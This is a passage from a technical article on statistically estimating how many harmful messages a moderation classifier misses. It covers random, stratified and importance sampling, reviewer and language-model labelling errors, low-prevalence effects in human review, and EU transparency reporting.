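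The same thing happens with a content classifier. Let T be the number of harmful messages it flagged and M the number it missed. If reviewers have labelled a share a of the first group and a share b of the second, the labelled data give

apparent recall = aT / (aT + bM)

If a and b are equal, the apparent recall equals the true recall. Suppose a team labels every flagged message in the example corpus and finds 50 of the 1,000 misses by searching. Then a is 1 and b is 0.05, so the apparent recall is 4,000 out of 4,050, or 98.8%, although the true recall is 80%.

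Dividing the 50 finds by b would give the correct total of 1,000 misses, but the team doesn't know b, only what share of the unflagged messages it read. If it read 1,000 messages from the 0.1 to 0.5 band, it read 0.1% of the unflagged messages but found 5% of the misses.

Extrapolating from a search for lookalikes can greatly overestimate the number of misses. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, such a search drew on 40 million posts and found 36 misses in 336 posts. Applying that rate to all 40 million would give 4.3 million misses, while the rate in the paper's random sample would give about 160,000.

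Another tempting approach is to compare two searches. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. For misses, the equivalent is

estimated misses = finds in search 1 × finds in search 2 / finds in both

This assumes that a miss found by one search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Suppose both searches cover only scores from 0.1 to 0.5, and each finds a random half of the 700 misses there. About 175 misses will turn up in both searches, so the estimate is 350 × 350 / 175, or 700. It leaves out the 300 misses that scored below 0.1. Agarwal and colleagues reject the method for a similar reason when they consider combining audits with appeals. An obviously wrong removal is more likely both to fail an audit and to be appealed, so the two sources aren't independent.

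### Random sampling

The simplest valid method is to label a random sample of the unflagged messages. Unlike an estimate from the scores alone, it also counts misses of kinds that the classifier doesn't recognise. With N unflagged messages, n labels and x misses among them,

estimated misses = N × x / n

standard error = N × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of unflagged messages that are harmful. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. In the example corpus, N is 994,000 and p is about 0.1%, so with 1,000 labels the standard error is about 1,000. That is as large as the number the team wants to estimate.

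Each miss in the sample adds 994 to the estimate. About 37% of samples contain no misses, another 37% contain one, and the rest contain two or more. If the team finds one miss, its estimate is almost exactly right, but the team can't know that. The exact 95% interval runs from 25 to about 5,500 misses, so recall could be anywhere from 42% to 99%.

If the team finds none, the estimate is zero, and so is the standard error calculated from the sample. That doesn't mean there is no uncertainty. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean labels in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still gives clean samples at least 5% of the time satisfies

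(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 1,000 messages labeled and none found harmful, the upper bound is 0.3%, or about 2,980 misses among the unflagged messages, so recall could still be as low as 57%.

A useful estimate of something this rare takes many labels. Wei and colleagues calculated that a random sample needs 1,532 labels to come within 20% of a true rate of 5.9% with 95% confidence, 9,508 for a rate of 1% and 95,941 for 0.1%. Halving the error takes about four times as many labels, so coming within 10% of a rate of 0.1% takes 383,762.

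To calculate recall from this result, the team also needs T, the number of harmful messages the classifier flagged. Reading 300 random flagged messages would give an estimate of T close to 4,000, with a standard error of about 160, so most of the uncertainty in recall comes from the estimate of missed messages.

Calculating recall from a single sample of all messages, flagged and unflagged, is less efficient because a sample of 1,000 from the example corpus would contain only about five harmful messages. The Bluesky audit used this kind of sample. Its recall was 22% (six of 27 unsafe posts), with a 95% Wilson interval of about 11% to 41%.

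Splitting those 27 posts makes the intervals even wider. The service caught six of the ten posts with kinds of harm that Bluesky labels automatically, so recall for these could be anywhere from 31% to 83%. It caught none of the other 17, whose kinds of harm moderators label by hand. The 3/n rule is only rough for such a small sample, but the exact calculation gives a similar upper bound on recall of 16%. The audit is therefore good evidence that the service missed most of the harm that needs labeling by hand, but weak evidence of how well automatic labeling worked.

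### Sampling within score bands

Sampling at random within each score band and weighting the results by the band's size, known as stratified sampling, gets more from the same number of labels. If band h contains N_h messages, and the team finds x_h misses among n_h labels,

estimated misses = sum over bands of N_h × x_h / n_h

variance = sum over bands of N_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

The standard error is the square root of the variance. It is smallest when the number of labels in each band is proportional to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)). This product is larger for bands that hold more messages or have a rate closer to one half. The table shows this allocation for 1,000 labels in the example corpus, rounded to whole numbers.

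| Score band | Messages | Misses | N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)) | Labels | Misses in the sample, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 14,000 | 700 | 3,051 | 185 | 9 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 80,000 | 200 | 3,995 | 242 | 0.6 |
| Below 0.01 | 900,000 | 100 | 9,486 | 574 | 0.06 |

The lowest band gets more than half of the labels even though it holds only a tenth of the misses, because it is so large that a small error in its estimated rate would cause a large error in the estimated total. Under this allocation the standard error is about 520, roughly half that of a random sample of the same size. Random sampling would need about 3,600 labels to match that accuracy.

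Splitting the labels equally among the three bands gives a standard error of about 590, nearly as good as the best allocation. Splitting them in proportion to band size gives 980, hardly better than random, because only 14 labels go to the band with most of the misses.

The standard error of 520 is also misleading, because the usual interval of two standard errors either side doesn't describe either of the two likely outcomes well. About 94% of the time, the 574 labels in the lowest band will include no misses, and the estimate will average about 900. The rest of the time, they will usually include one miss, which adds 1,568 to the estimate.

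After 574 clean labels, the 3/n rule still gives an upper bound of 0.52% on the harmful rate in the lowest band, or about 4,700 misses. If the other two bands contain another 900, recall could be as low as 42%. So the allocation that gives the best estimate isn't the best one for ruling out very low recall. A team that mainly wants a guarantee should put more labels in the lowest band, but showing with 95% confidence that the band contains no more than 100 misses would take about 27,000 labels, all of them clean.

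Forgetting to weight the bands can undo the benefit of sampling them separately. The Bluesky researchers measured precision on 1,000 labelled posts, divided almost equally among nine labels, and agreed with the service on 83.7% of them. Pornography accounts for about 71% of the times the service applied these labels in their data, and they agreed on every such post they checked, while "rude" accounts for about 2% and they agreed on only 51%. Weighting each label by how often the service applied it gives a precision of about 95%. The 83.7% figure is a fair average across kinds of harm, but it understates how often the labels the service applied were correct.

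### Stratified sampling in practice

Wei and colleagues tested stratified sampling on 1.7 million news comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. They simulated a platform's moderation system with a crude filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, compared with 94.1% for removing nothing, and it caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

The researchers already had labels for all the comments, so they could hide the labels, reveal a few at a time and compare each estimate with the truth. After filtering, 4.1% of the remaining comments were toxic. Estimating that rate to within 20% would require labeling about 2,250 randomly sampled comments, and would put the filter's recall between 28.9% and 37.9%.

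The bands came from the scores of a separate classifier, which was trained on 100,000 comments and then scored the rest. The best version of the method reduced the number of labels needed by up to half, while the worst was no better than random sampling. Bands with equal numbers of comments worked better than bands of equal width. A weak or unfair classifier makes the bands less useful, but it doesn't bias the estimate, because people still label the sample.

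The best allocation depends on the rate of harmful items in each band, which nobody knows beforehand. Wei and colleagues therefore label a small pilot sample from each band and use the results to allocate the remaining labels. They add one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot sample so that a band where the pilot found no harmful items still gets some of the remaining labels.

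That precaution makes the estimate less precise when harm is very rare. With a pilot of 50 labels per band in the example corpus, the imaginary item raises the estimated rate in the lowest band to 1.9%, when the true rate is 0.011%. Most of the remaining labels then go to that band, and the standard error is about 700 instead of 520. Dividing the labels equally among the three bands would have given a smaller error. Wei and colleagues also found in experiments that adding more bands didn't help at low rates, because each pilot then contained too few harmful items.

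They also estimated how well moderators of six Reddit communities removed personal attacks in December 2022. They labelled 400 visible comments from each community, and stratifying the sample cut the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. Records of removed comments were incomplete, so they assumed every removed comment was an attack, which makes their figures upper limits. Recall was at most about 10% in r/politics and 84% in r/legaladvice.

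The paper's intervals for these figures are probably too narrow. In r/legaladvice, six of the 400 comments (1.5%) were attacks. The paper gives an interval of 1.25% to 1.75%, but the Wilson formula gives about 0.7% to 3.2%. Stratified sampling would narrow that somewhat, but not nearly enough to match the paper's interval. By the paper's own calculation, estimating that community's rate to within 20% would take about 5,000 labels even with stratified sampling. With the wider interval, the limit on recall could be from about 70% to 92%, while the paper gives 81% to 86%.

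### Giving each message its own chance of selection

Bands treat a message scored 0.11 the same as one scored 0.49. Importance sampling instead gives each message its own chance of selection and corrects for it afterwards. If each draw selects message i with probability q_i, then

estimated misses = sum over the misses found of 1 / (n × q_i)

A message with half the usual chance of being selected counts twice as much when selected. This makes the estimate correct on average whatever the selection probabilities are, as long as every harmful message the classifier missed has some chance of being selected.

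The obvious method, selecting messages in proportion to how likely they are to be harmful, works poorly. The table compares four methods for making 1,000 draws from the unflagged messages of the example corpus, using the true rate in each band as the likelihood of harm.

| Chance of selection | Misses found, on average | What one find counts for, from the highest band to the lowest | Standard error |
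|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all messages | 1 | 994 / 994 / 994 | 1,000 |
| Proportional to the rate | 35 | 20 / 400 / 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Proportional to the square root of the rate | 10 | 74 / 332 / 1,576 | 520 |
| Half the draws equal, half proportional to the rate | 18 | 39 / 570 / 1,790 | 570 |

Selecting items in proportion to the rate finds 35 times as many misses as random sampling but estimates the total no better. Most samples contain nothing from the lowest band, and when one does, a single miss found there counts as 9,000. Selecting in proportion to the square root of the rate is the best choice in theory, and it does about as well as the best allocation across bands.

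In practice a team has only the scores, which may predict the true rates poorly. If the classifier gives threats in an unfamiliar language a score of zero, a method that selects items in proportion to their scores will never choose them, and the team won't be able to tell from the results that they were missed. Drawing half of the sample at random prevents this. In the example, doing so reduces accuracy only slightly, and no harmful item found can have more than twice the weight it would have in a fully random sample.

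Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combine the two methods in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They divide the items into groups, choose how many to label from each group in proportion to its size, and give items within a group unequal chances of being selected. The grouping limits how much misleading scores can worsen the estimate, and the unequal chances help when the groups are uninformative.

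They tested the combination on six datasets by comparing its average squared error with that of a random sample of the same size. The best evidence for rare errors comes from a proprietary dataset of 342,035 cases, 0.44% of which the classifier got wrong. With 500 labels, the combined method was 6.3 times as efficient as random sampling, meaning a random sample would need about 6.3 times as many labels to do as well. Importance sampling alone was 4.2 times as efficient, and stratified sampling alone 2.6 times. On a small set of breast cancer cases, importance sampling alone was slightly less efficient than random sampling, at 0.92 times, but the combination was 1.65 times as efficient.

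The combined method didn't always win, as this table of the paper's counterexamples shows.

| Dataset | Labels | Combined method | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (Digits) | 80 | 2.20 | Importance sampling, 3.44 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 750 | 1.59 | Importance sampling, 1.62 |
| Proprietary data | 2,500 | 4.53 | Importance sampling, 4.86 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.97 | Adaptive importance sampling, 10.31 |
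| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,400 | 9.27 | Adaptive importance sampling, 12.82 |

The second and third differences are well within the margin of error. The adaptive method updates the chances of selection as labels come in, so it suits a team that can label in several rounds. None of the public datasets involved content moderation, and the experiments measured errors of all kinds, so the gains for misses alone could be larger or smaller. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tried several settings for how strongly the score affects selection, but a team with no labels can't choose the best one in advance.

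### When a sample contains almost no misses

A classifier built by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research shows how hard it is to measure very high recall. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system meant to continue stories without injuring any of the characters. A language model proposed the next sentence, and the classifier rejected it if it scored above a very low threshold, about 0.002. This also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences.

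The team had two people label each of 100,033 random story snippets, with a third to settle disagreements. The labelers found 2,447 snippets with an injury, and the first version of the classifier had missed two of them. Its recall was therefore 99.92%, with an exact 95% interval of about 99.7% to 99.99%.

The researchers cared most about how often the finished system would produce an injury. It kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one, so every story opening led to one accepted sentence. In the random snippets, however, openings that usually led to violence were under-represented among the accepted sentences. The team corrected for this by weighting each snippet:

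weight = 1 / share of sentences for that opening that the classifier accepts

It estimated the share by generating 100 sentences for each opening, so the weights ran from 1 to 100. The weighted failure rate was 3.0 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of 0 to 7.0.

Ziegler and colleagues warn that this interval is probably too narrow. They calculated it by drawing repeatedly from their own sample, which can't account for kinds of failure absent from that sample. One more miss with a weight near 100 would have raised the estimated rate considerably. The interval's lower end is zero because about one redraw in seven contains neither of the two failures they found, but those failures show that the true rate is above zero.

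Even this many labels couldn't show whether retraining had improved the classifier, because three later versions missed three, two and two of the same 2,447 snippets. The paper suggests that plain random sampling is probably the only unbiased way to measure such a low rate. Stratified sampling is also unbiased, but it needs fewer labels only if the scores separate riskier items from safer ones. Every sentence the classifier accepted had scored below about 0.002, so the scores may have done little to distinguish the riskier ones.

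The researchers later said that their first public account of the results had been too positive. They had hoped for a classifier that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through, and concluded that they had fallen well short. Failures still turned up in random samples, and retraining hadn't made them rarer.

### A ceiling on recall from confirmed reports

Confirmed user reports set a minimum for the number of misses, so they also set a maximum for recall. If T is the number of harmful items the platform removed and C is the number of misses it confirmed after user reports, then

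recall ≤ T / (T + C)

In the example corpus, 40 confirmed reports would give a ceiling of 99% on recall. It would take 211 confirmed reports to contradict a claim of 95% recall. If users report few misses, the ceiling is still correct but too high to be informative.

The first condition Agarwal and colleagues set for this bound is that T must not be too low. A platform doesn't know exactly how many of its removals were correct, and using an estimate can produce a false ceiling on recall. In their example, a platform correctly removes 100 items and confirms five misses, so recall is at most 100 out of 105, or 95.2%. If an audit wrongly puts precision at 95%, T becomes 95 and the formula gives a ceiling of 95 out of 100, or 95%, which is too low. The safe choice is to count every removal as correct. In the example corpus, that makes T 6,000, and ruling out 95% recall would take 316 confirmed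 reports.

T must also include harmful items removed by any other route, such as a spam sweep or an account ban. Omitting them makes the ceiling too low, and Agarwal and colleagues consider this condition the most fragile. Finally, some confirmed reports may not be genuine misses, perhaps because the policy changed after the item appeared. If up to a share d of them are doubtful, the platform should replace C with (1 − d)C.

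When the numbers are large, the bound can be informative even if we assume that every removal was correct. In another of their examples, a platform makes 1,000,000 removals and confirms 140,000 misses, so its recall is at most 87.7%. But a low number of confirmed reports isn't evidence of high recall, because a platform that makes reporting difficult will have fewer of them.

### Setting the threshold by known harmful items

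Some teams try to avoid misses by lowering the classifier's threshold until it catches every harmful item they know about. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) include such a "pessimistic" threshold in their tests of toxicity classifiers, setting it at the lowest score that still gives perfect recall on their evaluation set.

Perfect recall on known items doesn't carry over to new ones, but there is a simple limit on how much worse it can be. Suppose a team has n harmful items and draws one more at random from the same population. If no scores are tied, each of the n + 1 items is equally likely to have the lowest score. The new item falls below the threshold only if it is the lowest, so

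average share of new harmful items missed = 1 / (n + 1)

Ties can only reduce this average, because an item at the threshold still gets flagged. With 99 known items, the average is 1%, though a particular team may miss more. If a share r of all harmful items score below the threshold, the chance that none of the n known items score below it is (1 − r)^n, so the 95% upper limit on r is about 3/n again, or 3% with 99 items.

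The calculation works only if the known items are a random sample of harmful items, and they rarely are. Suppose a team collects the 4,000 harmful messages that the classifier flagged in the example corpus and sets the threshold at their lowest score. The formula gives an expected miss rate of about 0.025% for new harmful messages. But all 4,000 scored at least 0.5, so the threshold stays at 0.5 or above, and the classifier still misses at least 20%.

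To find 50 harmful messages by random sampling, the team would have to label about 10,000 messages. There is a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 would score below 0.01, and a threshold low enough to catch it would flag more than 100,000 messages. The team could instead accept missing a few of the 50 and choose a higher threshold.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the internal states produced by known toxic texts and calculated how much of the modelled region each classifier would flag. For their BERT classifier, moving from the standard threshold to the pessimistic one raised coverage from 55% to 100%. The model only represents texts like those it was fitted to, so the 100% doesn't cover kinds of toxicity missing from that set.

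### Recall in European transparency reports

The EU's requirement to report recall improves on a draft template that Wei and colleagues criticised, which required only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". The final regulation, as Agarwal and colleagues quote it, requires the figures "for automatically removed content". Platforms must also describe how they calculated the figures, and the largest must break them down by official EU language.

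The wording is awkward because nobody can calculate recall from removed content alone. A platform also has to estimate how much harmful content it left up, and the regulation doesn't prescribe a method. The breakdown by language greatly increases the number of labels needed. If one in 1,000 unflagged items is a miss, estimating that rate to within 20% in each of the 24 official languages would take about 2.3 million labels in total with random sampling. Stratified sampling might halve that.

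Recall also depends on which items are counted. Wei and colleagues suggest counting either everything visible on the platform or only the items that users have reported. Recall on reported items is easier to measure, but it leaves out harmful items that nobody reported. They also suggest that a service like Snapchat, where most content isn't public, might count views instead of items, so that a missed video would count more the more it was watched.

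Agarwal and colleagues point out that because the law doesn't define accuracy, a platform could base it on a fresh review of sampled decisions or on the share of decisions that users didn't get overturned. The second method costs almost nothing, and the platform could raise the resulting figure by granting fewer complaints. The law also doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance, so a platform can publish a low figure without breaking any commitment.

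These gaps make it hard to interpret the near-perfect figures in most platforms' harmonised reports. A platform that checks all its removals but only a few unflagged items will get near-perfect recall through verification bias alone. To tell whether that happened, a reader would need to know how many unflagged items the platform checked, how it chose them, and how many were harmful.

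## Errors in the labels and by the reviewers

The calculations so far have assumed that reviewers label every message correctly. When misses are rare, a careful reviewer's mistakes can easily outnumber them.

Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of harmful messages and wrongly labels 1% of harmless ones as harmful. After reading all 994,000 unflagged messages in the example corpus, the reviewer would have found 900 of the 1,000 misses but also labelled 9,930 harmless messages as harmful. The estimated miss rate would be 1.09%, when the true rate is 0.10%. Even with the correct count of 4,000 harmful messages among the flagged ones, estimated recall would be 27% instead of 80%.

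Almost all of this error comes from the 1% of harmless messages that reviewers label harmful. A reviewer who missed a tenth of the harmful messages but never labeled a harmless one harmful would estimate recall at 82%. Among the flagged messages, the same 1% adds only 20 harmless messages to the count. Reviewers may therefore be accurate enough to measure precision but far too inaccurate to measure recall.

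### Correcting for known error rates

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Let π be the share of unflagged messages that are harmful, s the share of harmful messages that the reviewer labels harmful, and f the share of harmless messages that the reviewer labels harmful. The share of all unflagged messages that the reviewer labels harmful is then

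r = sπ + f(1 − π)

r − f = π(s − f)

π = (r − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Medical papers usually write it in terms of sensitivity (s) and specificity (1 − f). As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, the correction fails if s equals f, because the reviewer is then equally likely to label a message harmful whether or not it is, and the labels carry no information.

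In the example corpus, the correction gives (0.010895 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.10%, which is the true rate. But the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so the result depends heavily on the exact value of f. The table shows the result when the reviewer's actual f is 1% but the team assumes a slightly different value.

| Assumed share of harmless messages condemned | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
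|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6,547 | 38% |
| 0.9% | 2,114 | 65% |
| 1.0% (correct) | 1,000 | 80% |
| 1.05% | 442 | 90% |
| 1.1% | −117 | 103% |

A mistake about s does much less harm. Assuming 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only to 1,127 misses.

A team could measure f by giving the reviewer 1,000 messages known to be harmless. If the reviewer judged ten of them harmful, the 95% interval for f would run from 0.5% to 1.8%, wider than the range in the table. Estimating the misses to within 20% would take about 1.2 million known harmless messages, more than the whole corpus contains. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the correction often gives negative results and treats the error rates as known when they are estimates.

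Recent studies that used language models as labellers ran into these limits. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether titles recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a language model for finding defects in AI agents' work. In one batch, people had confirmed 23 defects but the model reported none, so r was zero and the correction couldn't give a positive number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces any negative result with zero. This avoids an impossible number, but a reader could mistake the zero for evidence that there was nothing to find.

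### Five million crash reports

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, wanted to know how many of 5,018,079 Texas police crash reports mention a pregnancy, and found that about one in 1,000 do. They chose not to apply the correction to the whole collection at once. They argue that it would be invalid at that rate, because any labeller short of near perfect would produce more false positives than there are real cases.

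An initial keyword search picked out 6,840 reports. Jev, a model that answers set questions with a probability, confirmed 78% of these. Human readers checked a sample of 174 and found Jev's decisions almost entirely correct, so the correction for its errors was stable and made little difference.

Jev also read a random sample of 499,306 of the remaining reports and marked 45 as mentioning a pregnancy. Readers checked 42 of those and confirmed only 14. Jev had wrongly marked only about six reports in every 100,000, yet two-thirds of the marked reports that readers checked were wrong. Rafe and Das estimated that the keyword search had missed 148 pregnancies, but without the human check the estimate would have been about 450.

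A team counting a classifier's misses can do the same by having a second reviewer read every message the first one judged harmful. In the example corpus, if both reviewers have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently, they will both judge 810 misses and 99 harmless messages to be harmful. Estimated recall is then 81%, and only about 11 messages in every 1,000 need the second reading. But if their mistakes aren't independent, and the second reviewer repeats 30% of the first one's mistakes on harmless messages, both will judge about 3,000 harmless messages to be harmful, and estimated recall will be 51%.

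### The worst misses may be wrong labels

Reading the misses in ranked order starts with the lowest-scoring messages labeled harmful, and their labels are the least trustworthy. The table shows this for a reviewer who finds 90% of harmful messages and wrongly labels 1% of harmless ones as harmful.

| Score band | Real misses found | Harmless messages condemned | Share of apparent misses that are wrong labels |
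|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 630 | 133 | 17% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 180 | 798 | 82% |
| Below 0.01 | 90 | 8,999 | 99% |

Most of the lowest-scoring apparent misses would be the reviewer's mistakes. The 1% error rate is probably too high for the lowest band, since few people would label a question about bus routes as harmful. But even if the reviewer mislabeled only 0.1% of the harmless messages in that band, the apparent misses would include 900 wrong labels alongside the 90 real misses.

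Researchers use the same effect to clean datasets. Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2021) calculates a model's average confidence in each label among the items that carry it. It then flags an item as probably mislabelled if the model's confidence in a different label is at least the average for that label. A list of a classifier's most confident errors is therefore almost the same as a list of suspected wrong labels, and the scores can't show whether the classifier or the label is wrong for a given item.

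De Andrade and colleagues had judges examine the hardest errors. The judges blamed wrong labels for up to a third of them, most often among the product reviews. Those labels came from customers' star ratings, so a customer who praised a product but clicked one star would have created a wrong label. The judges knew which label was the dataset's and which was the model's, which may have affected their verdicts. The datasets were also balanced between positive and negative reviews. The share of wrong labels among the confident errors could be much higher when one class is as rare as misses are.

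Correcting only the labels that differ from the classifier's decisions introduces a new bias. In the example, the reviewer labeled 100 harmful items as harmless, and the classifier had missed them too, so nobody would check them again. Rereading a random sample of the items where the label and the classifier match, as well as those where they differ, gives an estimate of how often both are wrong.

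### Overlooking rare targets

Reviewers may miss a larger share of harmful cases when such cases are rare. The best evidence comes from experiments on visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among overlapping photographs in an imitation of baggage screening. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

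Later experiments found the effect with letters, road hazards and mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

The effect can be much larger for even rarer targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports "catastrophically low" detection rates for the rarest targets. Players looking for illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The classifier's misses make up about 0.1% of the unflagged messages in the example corpus. If reviewers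 recognised only 27% of these misses and labelled no harmless messages as harmful, recall would appear to be 94%.

All of these experiments used images. Someone who reads a whole message can't overlook a threat in quite the way that a searcher overlooks a knife in an image, though a tired reviewer who skims might. The effect seems likely to have the same direction in text, but its size is uncertain.

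Reviewers make some errors by accidentally pressing the wrong button. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that after hundreds of empty images, people get used to pressing "absent" and sometimes do so too quickly. A button that lets reviewers change their last answer is an easy way to catch these errors.

### Standards that widen

People may also start to count more things as harmful when clear cases become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. These students, unlike those who saw a constant mixture, began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

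Six further studies varied the design. The effect still appeared when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when the change was sudden. It reversed when blue dots became more common. In another version, the researchers told some students to be consistent, and gave others the same instruction plus a $10 bonus for following it. On the scale of their statistical model, the effect was about 30% smaller with the instruction and bonus, but larger with the instruction alone.

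The last study is closest to content review. Eighty-four students approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, and for some of the students the share of unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4%. Those students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it is a remedy. All the participants in the seven studies were Harvard students, and nobody gave them a written policy with examples, which might have kept their standards more consistent.

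If reviewers react the same way, then as obvious threats disappear from the unflagged messages, they might start labeling rude jokes as harmful. A team could then improve its classifier and see no improvement in its measured results. Rescoring old messages wouldn't reveal this, because the classifier's scores would be the same as before. The team can instead slip messages from earlier months into the current batch and check whether reviewers still give them the same labels.

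Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when targets are rare in visual search, people usually report fewer of them, both correctly and mistakenly. In the experiments by Levari and colleagues, rarity made people report more. Cox is studying the role of feedback in the two effects. A team can't assume that its reviewers will err in one direction or that their errors will cancel out.

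### Scores, context and policy

A reviewer who sees a score of 0.02 next to a veiled threat may decide the threat is harmless, and one who sees 0.98 next to a joke may look for a reason to label it harmful. Both reactions make the labels agree more with the classifier, so its precision and recall look better than they are. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges this weakness in its human labels, because the labelling form displayed the model's verdict, "which anchors toward it". A list sorted by score, or a queue that the reviewer knows contains only unflagged messages, reveals much the same information.

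Other errors happen because the reviewer sees too little. "I know which bus your daughter takes" could come from a stalker or from a helpful neighbour, and the reviewer would need the rest of the conversation to tell which. Showing reviewers more of the conversation makes each review longer and exposes more private information. In the crash study, an automated check found that 37% of the reports in the reviewers' sample still seemed to contain a name, an address or another identifier after two rounds of removal.

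Reviewers who understand a message sometimes still disagree about whether the policy forbids it. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't resolve this because it assumes that each message has one right label. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, the paper's own authors judged the random posts, and judges with a narrower idea of rudeness might have arrived at a different recall. Adding reviewers would give a more precise average of the competing readings, but someone responsible for the policy has to choose between them.

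How often reviewers disagree also depends on the score. Rafe and Das had two people read the same 229 reports and judge whether each mentioned a pregnancy. They agreed on more than nine in ten of the reports to which the model gave its highest or lowest probabilities, but on only about two in three of those in the middle. Judging whether a message is a threat is harder, so moderators will probably disagree more often.

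### Language models as labellers

Language models can label far more messages than people can, but some, like Gemma 3, flag many times more posts than people do. Even much better labellers aren't accurate enough to count rare misses on their own. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made a similar point, and it wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. A labeller with that error rate would wrongly flag about 32,000 harmless messages among the unflagged ones in the example corpus. Because the test had only 94 such pairs, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

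*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to a language model's labels, using error rates measured on a human-labelled set. This assumes that the model has the same error rates on the new items. That assumption is weak for misses, because the classifier has already removed the harmful messages that are easiest to recognise.

Suppose a language model detects 90% of harmful messages in general but only half of those the classifier missed, because both models miss the same coded threats. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If the team uses the 90% and 1% rates to correct its count, it will estimate 551 misses and a recall of 88%. If the language model misses everything the classifier missed, the estimated number of misses will be about zero. To detect these shared errors, the team needs to test the language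 model on misses found another way, such as through user reports.

Direct evidence on shared errors is limited. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* tested whether its language model judge favoured titles from a model made by the same company, and found no difference. But whether a film is in a catalogue is a question of fact, and two models could agree on such facts and still share gaps in their knowledge of slang or dialect.

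The same paper shows that a total can be nearly right even when individual labels are wrong. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled out, so its overall rate was only four percentage points too low. In a collection with almost no positives, the errors would not cancel out this way because nearly all of them would be false positives.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers a method that doesn't divide by an uncertain difference between error rates. People label a random sample, the language model labels both the sample and everything else, and

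estimate = rate in the human labels + λ × (model's rate on all items − model's rate in the sample)

If the model flags a larger share of the sample than of the whole collection, the sample is probably more harmful than average, so the formula lowers the estimate. The analyst chooses λ to make the result as precise as possible. If the model is poor, λ will be near zero and the result will be close to an ordinary estimate from the human labels. The method can therefore tolerate the model's errors, including those it shares with the classifier, but mistakes in the human labels directly affect the result.

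### What the safeguards cost

Rafe and Das hid the scores from the reviewers and shuffled the messages. Both steps have only minor drawbacks. Reviewers work a little more slowly because they can't read similar messages together, and anyone who needs the scores to form a hypothesis has to wait until the labeling is finished.

Shuffling flagged and unflagged messages into one batch also helps, and a team that estimates recall needs labels for both anyway. With 300 flagged messages and 1,000 unflagged ones, about 15% of the batch is harmful, so reviewers have less reason to stop expecting harm. But nearly all the harmful examples come from the flagged messages, so reviewers might start to expect harm to be obvious. The written policy should therefore include some subtle examples.

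The team can estimate what share of harmful messages the reviewers catch by planting known ones among the messages they read. If the reviewers catch 45 out of 50, the 95% interval for that share is 79% to 96%, which is precise enough because the correction isn't very sensitive to it. Planting 50 messages adds 5% to the work of reading 1,000. The planted messages should include some that the classifier missed and that were found by other means, because reviewers will find it easier to recognise the ones it caught. The team also has to leave the planted messages out of the count.

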